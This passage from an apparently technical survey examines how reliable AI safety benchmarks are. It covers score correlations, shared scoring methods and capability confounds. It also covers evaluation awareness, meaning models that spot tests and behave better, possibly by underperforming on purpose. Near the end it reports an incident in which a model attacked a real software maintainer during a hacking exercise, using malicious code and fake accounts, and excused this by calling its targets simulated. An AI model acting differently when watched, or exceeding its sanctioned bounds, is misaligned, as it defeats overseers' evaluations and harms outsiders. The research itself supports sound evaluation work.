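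Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879) for a single safety score that averages all four benchmarks and all four ways of running the model. The interval is wide because the calculation uses only five models (one of the six had no usable sycophancy data), and more responses from the same five would not narrow it much. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58, with a similarly wide interval. Gringras concludes that the data don't support using one combined score to decide whether to release a model.

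The model × benchmark interaction was the largest source of error in the combined score, at 58.8% of the random variance. Adding benchmarks would therefore help here, unlike adding items in Noël's study. Gringras projects a coefficient of 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. Nearly all of that gain would come from the benchmarks, since the coefficient would be about 0.50 with twelve benchmarks and the original four ways of running the model, based on the reported figures. By the same arithmetic, reaching 0.80 would take almost fifty benchmarks, though uncertainty in the starting estimate makes this only a rough guide.

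Whether the model × benchmark interaction counts as error depends on the claim. If a model resists social bias but flatters its users, the interaction partly reflects a real difference in how it behaves. The interaction is error only for someone who wants a single number for overall safety. A developer who reports sycophancy separately needs variety within the sycophancy test, starting with the response format, rather than additional benchmarks of bias or truthfulness.

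## What correlations between safety benchmarks show

Researchers rarely know how often a model misbehaves in real use, so they usually can't calculate an evaluation's error directly. Scores are much easier to collect, and several research groups have run many benchmarks on many models and correlated the results. Two benchmarks can be highly correlated without duplicating each other, and a low correlation doesn't mean that their errors are independent.

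### Score correlation and error correlation

Suppose a model's score on a benchmark is the sum of three parts. The *trait* is what the benchmark's designers want to measure, such as how often the model deceives users. The *method effect* is how far the test design, such as the judge or the response format, raises or lowers that model's score. The rest is noise specific to the benchmark. If two benchmarks measure the same trait by the same method, and the three parts are unrelated, then across models

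covariance of the scores = trait variance + method variance

covariance of the errors = method variance

Three invented pairs of benchmarks show how far apart the two correlations can be. Each benchmark's scores have a total variance of 10:

| Pair | Trait variance | Method variance | Noise variance | Score correlation | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, sound method | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
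| Same trait, flawed method | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated traits, flawed method | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Both pairs of benchmarks that measure the same trait have a score correlation of 0.80. Adding more such benchmarks would average away nearly all the error with the sound method, but with the flawed method the effective number of evaluations could never exceed 1.4. The pair that measures unrelated traits has the most closely correlated errors, even though it looks the most independent.

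In this section, errors vary across models, whereas the earlier sections considered how they would vary if one suite were rebuilt repeatedly. Correlations across models therefore can't show an error that is the same for every model. If a judge lowered every model's failure rate by 3 points, every correlation would stay the same.

In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) use a similar decomposition for language models. They note that using a single score for a leaderboard implicitly assumes that the method effect is about zero.

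### Crossing traits with methods

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing four kinds of correlation. If the methods are independent of each other, different things can raise each kind:

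| Pair of tests | What can make them correlate |
|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | The trait and the method |
| Same trait, different methods | The trait |
| Different traits, same method | The method, and any real link between the traits |
| Different traits, different methods | Any real link between the traits |

For example, a team could score both sycophancy and sabotage with a judge that reads transcripts and with a script that checks records. If the judge's sycophancy scores correlate more with its sabotage scores than with the script's sycophancy scores, the scoring method is affecting the results more than the behavior is.

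Campbell and Fiske wanted tests of the same trait by different methods to correlate clearly above zero. These correlations also had to be stronger than those between tests of different traits, even tests that share a method. Finally, they wanted the traits to relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods were used. In their invented example, tests of two traits correlate at 0.51 when they use the same method and at 0.22 when they use different methods. This gap indicates a method effect.

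The real tests they reviewed did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a 1937 study of animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when an activity wheel measured both, but two different measures of hunger correlated at 0.48.

The design can't distinguish a trait from a cause that affects every method in it. Campbell and Fiske accept that independence between methods is a matter of degree, and they point out that the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose. For example, a model's readiness to refuse is the trait in a test of harmful requests, but it is a method effect in a test of honesty that counts every refusal as honest.

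### Shared concept against shared format

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, using 53 models. They labeled each benchmark with the concept it claims to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores on each pair of the remaining 48.

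Scores on benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, were consistently positively correlated. But among safety benchmarks labeled refusal, bias or safety detection (recognizing unsafe content), many pairs with the same label had correlations near or below zero.

Desai and colleagues could not measure every concept with every method, because existing benchmarks don't cover all the combinations. They came close for bias, since several benchmarks test for both race and gender bias. A benchmark's race scores correlated more strongly with its own gender scores than with another benchmark's race scores, a pattern similar to the one in the classmates' ratings from 1934.

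They also compared how concept and format influenced correlations among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that a language model judges. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced the formats to two, judge-scored and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

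This is the clearest sign so far that a shared scoring method can make safety benchmarks look alike. But "format" here includes both the scoring method and how the model answers. Judge-scored benchmarks let the model write freely, which may change its actual behavior, as the sycophancy results in the previous section suggest. Also, when most benchmarks for a concept use the same format, the regression can separate the effects of concept and format only through exceptions. One is SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal test that grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the judge-scored refusal tests.

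Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their label suggests. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, asks, for example, whether a man or a woman is strong when the text doesn't say. Picking the man may show bias, poor reasoning, or both. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases.

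### What refusal benchmarks have in common

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected responses from 192 models, 134 of which had complete scores for the factor analysis. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with an *item response model*, which accounts for how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates models, rather than using raw pass rates.

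One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three, although they say that the data can't cleanly decide between two and three. They named the factors after the benchmarks in each, but the factors also line up with how those benchmarks score responses:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
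| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained classifier or text-comparison model |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

The scoring methods could therefore account for part of this structure. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. AdvBench groups with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark that is also scored by searching for set phrases. Differences between the prompts could produce the same grouping, and telling the two explanations apart would require scoring all eight benchmarks the same way.

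Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test models with harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher by answering harmless requests that look harmful. The simplest explanation is that some models refuse more requests of every kind. An average over the suite would hide this, because a model that refuses indiscriminately could gain on the two harmful-request benchmarks and lose only on OR-Bench-Hard.

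The 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores is compatible with the two counting as any number of independent evaluations between 1.06 and two. Putting 0.89 into the formula for the effective number of evaluations gives 1.06, but this wrongly treats the correlation between scores as a correlation between errors. If the benchmarks share only the trait they measure, their errors are uncorrelated and they count as two.

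Even a single benchmark can combine several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of its datasets might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but on three of them models pass 92% to 94% of items on average. With pass rates that high, scores vary too little between models to show whether two tests measure the same thing.

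Stewart and colleagues therefore concentrated on the fourth dataset, HarmBench, and the responses of 81 AI models. They compared item response models by how well they predicted responses left out of the fitting. The best item response model that gave each AI model a single ability had a prediction error (log loss) of 0.322. Giving each AI model separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. The abilities for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785, while the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603.

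Copyright may differ from the other categories because reproducing a protected text depends on whether the model has memorized it, as well as on whether it complies. The judging may also contribute, since copyright was the category where the wording of the judge's prompt mattered most in the study by Zhang in the previous section. After Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separating direct from embedded requests still improved predictions, but by much less.

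Combining these abilities can also create misleading differences between developers. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability, the two groups differed on 13 items. When they compared models with the same ability on the relevant type of request, the groups differed on only one. This doesn't rule out real differences between the developers, since the separate abilities may already account for them.

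### Agent benchmarks that barely agree

Benchmarks for agents (models that act through software tools) agree with each other much less than HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares how four of them rank twelve models. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, and ODCV-Bench tests whether they break rules to meet a target. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W), slightly below the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would score on average.

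*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which asks models whether recorded transcripts are unsafe. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm but the second worst on InjecAgent and the worst at recognizing harmless transcripts on R-Judge. Wang and colleagues compared their data with random numbers and found no common factors that stood out, but they consider 18 models too few to support any claim about underlying factors.

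Correlations from a small set of models can be misleading. In early results from seven models, AgentHarm safety and the recognition of harmless transcripts had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Among random sets of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with 18 models, two unrelated benchmarks could easily show a correlation as large as 0.4 by chance.

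Agent benchmarks can disagree even when their designs are similar. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 34 use a sandbox (an isolated imitation of real software), 28 score behavior by fixed rules, and 24 measure only safety, without checking whether the agent can do useful work. If every model scores 5 points better in a sandbox than it would in real use, all 34 sandboxed benchmarks share that error, even if their rankings correlate poorly.

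### General capability as a common cause

A model's general capability can affect its results on many safety tests at once. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this with 26 chat models of the time, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. They first reduced scores on a dozen capability benchmarks to the single dimension along which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variance. They then correlated each model's position on this dimension with its safety scores, where higher always meant safer:

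| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 |
| Three tests of resistance to jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for weapons) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. The models they tested are now old and the exact figures may have changed, but Desai and colleagues found a similar overlap in 2026. In that study, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same safety concept.

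Capability can make two benchmarks correlate even if they have nothing else in common. If each correlates with capability at 0.8, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If one correlates with capability at 0.8 and the other at −0.67, they will correlate with each other at about −0.54. Researchers can remove capability's contribution by calculating a *partial correlation*, which measures how far two scores still move together after accounting for capability. If the first pair of benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.75, their partial correlation would be only about 0.31.

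Such an adjustment can remove some of the trait being measured. If more capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, that is part of how truthful they are. Capability causes errors only when it moves a test result away from the target quantity.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, show how this happens with agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 moments from real phone sessions at which the next tap could do harm. At one of these, the user has asked for a song and the screen demands payment for a subscription. The agent can stop and ask the user, which is safe, or pay, which is unsafe. It can also tap somewhere irrelevant, which does no harm but shows nothing about its judgment. Tang and colleagues counted the three outcomes separately for eight agents, including these four:

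| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Harmless (safe or neither) | Safe, when it took either action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% | 66.7% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 58.5% | 20.2% |

A test that counted only harm would rank AutoGLM above Gemini, although AutoGLM chose the safe action less than a third as often. Across the eight agents, success on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.906 with taking either a safe or an unsafe action, but only at 0.239 with choosing the safe one when the agent acted. The 0.239 is very uncertain because it comes from only eight agents.

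An experiment gives stronger evidence that an agent can appear safe because it is incapable. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from 200 cases, the average share of irrelevant actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and the share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Judged only by their unsafe actions, the agents would have seemed safer once they could no longer see the screen.

Tests that count failed attempts as safe can all overrate the safety of the same weak agents. AgentHarm is one such test, because its safety score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes. A weak agent's score may therefore be a poor predictor of what it would do after an upgrade. Measuring safe actions separately from failed attempts removes this source of error without more benchmarks.

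However, capability doesn't correlate in the same direction with every agent test. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a combined score on two knowledge exams correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the set to 40 models. Correlations also depend on the scoring rule. The same R-Judge verdicts correlated with MMLU, one of the exams, at 0.76 under the benchmark's headline metric, but at 0.16 when the score counted only the harmless transcripts that a model recognized as harmless. A model that calls every transcript unsafe would score 0.690 on the headline metric, higher than five of the 21 models.

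### Why high and low correlations are compatible

A correlation of 0.89 between two refusal benchmarks is consistent with a median of 0.22 between agent benchmarks, because the refusal benchmarks have more in common. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure nearly the same behavior in the same format, and both use language models as judges, so the shared behavior and the shared method can both raise their correlation. Many of the pairs in the study by Desai and colleagues share a concept but not a format. R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm test different behaviors and score them in different ways.

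The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are tested. Suppose two benchmarks measure the same trait, with independent errors that each have a variance of 4. Across models whose trait variance is 16, their scores correlate at 0.8. Across a more uniform set with a trait variance of 4, they correlate at 0.5, even though the errors have not changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models ranging from about 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and a range that wide tends to raise correlations.

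Noise in benchmark scores lowers the correlations between them without making a suite any better. If two traits have a true correlation of 0.8 but noise makes up 40% of the variance in each score, the observed correlation is 0.48. Li and colleagues ran only 50 items per model on AgentHarm and on InjecAgent, so noise probably explains some of the disagreement they found.

A low correlation between benchmarks can also mean that the concept they measure has several distinct parts. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, including pulse, breathing and muscle tone, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. Bias may be similar, since a model can treat women unfairly in hiring decisions without using racial stereotypes in stories. Benchmarks for these two behaviors would correlate weakly even if both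 were accurate.

Weak correlations of this kind don't show whether the errors are independent. If one lenient nurse rates all five signs, every rating can be too high, even if the signs are barely related. Likewise, if one lenient judge scores every behavior in a safety suite, all the scores can be too high, even if the behaviors are very different.

Changing a suspected common cause and measuring again gives more direct evidence about errors. Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for exam scores, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models give harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. OpenAI models had graded both tests, so a shared grading error could have produced some of the agreement. When they replaced the AgentHarm scores with refusal rates judged by a Gemini model, the correlation fell only to 0.67. OpenAI's graders therefore seem to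 explain little of the agreement, unless Gemini makes the same mistakes, as judges from different companies often did in Kohli's panel.

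## When a model recognizes every test as a test

Evaluation awareness can cause the same error across many tests, as shared judges, templates and formats can, but it comes from the model rather than the tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, adding more tests won't help when it can recognize the new ones from the same clues.

For this to undermine a whole suite, four things have to be true:

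1. Tests contain clues that set them apart from real use, such as an unconvincing company or a multiple-choice format.
2. The same clues run through many of the tests.
3. The model notices the clues.
4. Once it has noticed, it behaves better than it otherwise would.

There is good evidence that models can detect such clues. There is mixed evidence on whether this improves their behavior, and researchers know very little about how often a model recognizes many tests together.

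### Fifty clean tests

Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes every test, while an unsafe model passes every test it recognizes and fails 30% of the others. The unsafe model recognizes any given test with probability 0.8.

If recognition is independent from test to test, an unsafe model fails each test with probability 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. It passes all fifty with probability 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model with fifty clean tests is unsafe:

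0.1 × 0.045 / (0.1 × 0.045 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.5%

Now suppose that one artifact reveals that all fifty are tests, so the model recognizes either all of them or none. With probability 0.8 it recognizes them all and passes. Otherwise it has almost no chance of passing all fifty, since 0.7^50 is about two in a hundred million. An unsafe model therefore passes every test about 80% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to 0.08/0.98, or about 8%.

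| Clean tests | Chance the model is unsafe, independent recognition | Chance the model is unsafe, one shared artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 8.2% |

Any single test provides the same evidence in both columns, because an unsafe model fails it 6% of the time either way. With a shared artifact, though, clean tests after the first ten add almost no evidence, so fifty clean tests provide less evidence than four with independent recognition.

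Real suites probably fall in between. If five artifacts each identify ten of the fifty tests as tests, and the model notices each artifact independently, a clean result lowers the chance to 3.6%. With ten artifacts that each identify five tests, the chance falls to 1.8%.

Recognition weakens only the evidence from passed tests. In this example a safe model never fails, so a single failure proves that the model is unsafe, whether or not it recognized the test.

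The example also assumes that recognition suppresses misbehavior completely, and the result depends heavily on it. If an unsafe model still failed 10% of the tests it recognized, it would rarely pass fifty in a row, and a clean result would lower the chance that it is unsafe to about 0.05%, even with one shared artifact. If it failed 1% of them, the chance would be about 5%. Partial suppression is a bigger problem when evaluators want to estimate a rate. A model that misbehaves 30% of the time in real use and 10% of the time in recognized tests would appear to misbehave a third as often as it does, however many tests they ran.

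### One policy behind all the results

Kaur gives a more general form of this limit. Suppose a model recognizes that it is in an evaluation and adopts a single policy for all of it, such as behaving well throughout. The model's safety then affects the test results only through its choice of policy, so the results can't contain more information about its safety than the policy does. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. The limit covers all the tests together, however informative each would have been alone, and scoring the same transcripts again with a better judge can't raise it.

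In the example with fifty tests and one artifact, an unsafe model has one of two policies. With probability 0.8 it passes every test, and otherwise it behaves as usual. A safe model always passes every test. If the evaluators could read the policy directly and learned that the model will pass every test, the odds that it is unsafe would be multiplied by 0.8, lowering the probability from 10% to 8.2%. A clean set of test results can only suggest that the model has this policy, so it can never lower the probability below 8.2%.

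Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. A 10% chance that the model is unsafe is 0.47 bits. Fifty tests would remove 0.43 bits on average if the model recognized or missed each one independently. If the model could recognize all the tests by one shared artifact, no number of them could remove more than 0.07 bits on average.

The cap does not apply to evidence that doesn't depend on the policy. For example, if a model treats monitored work inside a company as ordinary work, the monitoring can reveal behavior that the tests did not. The cap is also harmless if the model behaves the same way when it recognizes a test, because the policy is then its normal behavior. Kaur argues that a single policy is possible because models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, but does not measure how often models adopt one.

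### How well models tell tests from real use

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well twelve language models can tell evaluations from real use. Of its 746 transcripts, 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation or whether it arose from a genuine need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

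The main measure is the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model tested did best in each of the three closed-source families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

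A score of 0.89 doesn't mean that a model recognizes 89% of tests, so it can't replace the 0.8 in the example above. The researchers also treat their scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it on its own. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

The scores also depend on the real transcripts used for comparison. In a side experiment, six models each judged transcripts from all six. The identity of the model that wrote the deployment transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores, enough to change the ranking of the judges. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like real use. The effect remained even when another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. Models therefore seem to have recognizable styles, and if one auditor model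 writes all the user messages in a suite, its style could be a clue in every test.

Smaller models are worse at recognizing tests, and often rely on cruder cues. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. The researchers then varied the format and purpose of prompts separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance, because it had been calling almost anything in benchmark format a test.

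Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain their verdicts. Formatting and artificial details, such as made-up websites, accounted for over 90% of the reasons given by models under 5 billion parameters, but only about 60% for models of around 12 billion. Most of the other reasons involved recalling known benchmarks or working out what the prompt was for. The models' explanations may not match how they actually decided. If the trend continues in larger models, rewording tests will do less to disguise them, because a test for deception still has to offer an opportunity to deceive.

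### Clues that many tests share

Varied scenarios can still share one obvious flaw. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In each of the 100 scenarios, a model works on a cybersecurity exercise and might attack outsiders to complete it. The plots differ, but every scenario ran in Petri, with Claude Opus 5 inventing the results of the model's commands.

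In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Of the studies covered here, this comes closest to showing that one artifact can let a model recognize every test in a suite. With the same simulator, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the remaining six models in under 10%. Whether a suite has a shared artifact therefore depends on the model being tested, and a suite that worked for one generation of models may not work for the next.

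Because models recognize tests, UK AISI has also extended Petri with a more realistic setup that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Improving a shared tool removes a clue from every test that uses it, which takes far less work than fixing the tests one by one, but any clue that remains is still in all of them.

Another experiment shows recognition varying enormously between benchmarks. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes that it is under evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They ran it on 16 sets of prompts, including these:

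| Prompts | Answers with the sign | Answers with the sign, if told it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment (fictional office dilemmas) | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 0.0% | 6.3% |

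The model marked nearly every item on two benchmarks as a test and almost none on several others. Across the 15 sets that come from tests, the published rates imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.66. If the model recognizes one item as a test, it is therefore more likely to recognize others from the same benchmark, much as in the example where each artifact exposes a group of tests.

The pattern is also somewhat encouraging for safety suites, since this model rarely marked safety tests unless the prompt identified them as tests. It marked real conversations more often than HarmBench requests. However, these results come from one mid-sized model that the researchers trained to respond to fairly obvious cues, and the sign may not capture everything the model detects.

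### Recognition is not one ability

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness by asking a model directly, searching its reasoning for mentions of a test, reading its activations, and checking whether its behavior shifts. Nayan and colleagues found little evidence that such measures reflect one ability that a single number per model could capture. When they compared several kinds of measures across their models, only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant, the one between how well models detect tests and how they respond to changes in framing.

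A model can become better at recognizing evaluations while mentioning them less often. In a UK AISI comparison cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when testers asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of runs, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

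Activations are inconclusive evidence of whether a model recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that six open-weight models all distinguish evaluation prompts from real ones internally. But the strength of this signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Noël's experiment with framings showed that such readings also depend on how researchers construct the probe.

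Even direct questions can produce contradictory answers. In EvalDetectBench, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motive behind certain coding and office tasks was to measure its performance. On the same transcripts, when asked where the task came from, it pointed to an evaluation at least 89% of the time.

These measures are weakly linked, so whether one model recognizes many tests at once, as the fifty-test example requires, could depend on which kind of recognition researchers count. The weak links don't show that a model recognizes different tests independently, because they compare ways of measuring awareness across models, not one model's recognition across tests.

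Evaluators already act on one of these measures. Heidari and colleagues describe a case from a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The model had mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. This was a reasonable response to a high rate of such mentions, but given the figures for Opus 4.6, a low rate would not have shown that the results were reliable.

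### Whether recognition changes behavior

The most direct way to check is to tell a model it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models the same requests in English and five Indian languages, with and without a note saying that the conversation was a formal AI safety evaluation. The note raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 13.8 percentage points. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.9 points.

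The models also reacted to a much weaker hint. One note said that the company logged responses to improve its service, and another said that an AI safety team reviewed the logs. The models refused harmful requests 4.6 points more often with the second note than with the first, although neither mentioned a test.

A shared bias would produce a shift of this kind in every model and language. If all four models recognized a suite as a test, its results would overstate how often they refuse harmful requests. But the models still complied with some harmful requests after reading the note, so a long run of clean tests would still have been good evidence. Telling a model about a test may also affect it differently from letting it find out, because a note about a safety evaluation could work partly as an instruction to be careful.

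Nayan and colleagues found something that supports this reading. They gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench with various framings, and a language model judged the responses:

| Framing | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

Telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance at least as much as telling them that someone would grade them, so they may have been responding to any sign that the answer mattered, not to tests in particular. Only 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant change. That number fell to one when a keyword search replaced the judge, so a poor judge can hide the effect of recognition.

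Other researchers have edited the model's reasoning instead of its prompt. Donnelly and colleagues report that Amelie Knecht and colleagues (2026) added statements about being in a test to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and that this changed the answers slightly at most. They also cite a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, which found that such edits changed how often models took covert actions. Both results could be right, since a covert action in a long task may depend more on the model's written reasoning than a short answer does.

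Knecht's finding concerns what models write about tests, and deleting those sentences doesn't remove whatever led the models to write them. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, which examined models that had learned how evaluations work from training documents. This knowledge may make models behave more safely on benchmarks even when their reasoning never mentions a test. If so, it would be a common cause affecting every test that resembles the ones in the documents, and searching transcripts for mentions of a test would not reveal it.

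*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a small check that found no such distortion. Kaplan trained two small models on harmful advice and used a set of questions to measure how far their behavior had shifted. The questions that looked most like tests detected as much of the shift as the other questions did. Kaplan does not rule out an effect, and larger models are better at recognizing tests.

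### Replays of a real attack

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model targeted people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters, which suggested that it attacked them because it mistook them for part of the test.

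Järviniemi and colleagues checked this explanation in replays that UK AISI published in October 2026. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

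After about four pieces of information were added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 pieces added. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" cut this to three of 25 runs.

The stated belief in a simulation therefore doesn't seem to have caused the attack and may have been closer to an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. If a model convinces itself that it is in a test because this lets it finish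 a task, evaluators can't treat its mentions of tests simply as a cause of its behavior, since they are partly a result of it.

The replays are limited evidence. The model attacked in every observed run, so the replays could not show whether the extra information made it slightly more or less inclined to attack. The model was also already about to submit the code, and it might have recognized that the replays were themselves simulations. In its analysis of a separate incident, Anthropic likewise found that making it clearer that the setting was real had no meaningful effect on Mythos 5, although the model did stop when the evidence became unambiguous.

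### Better behavior or better recognition

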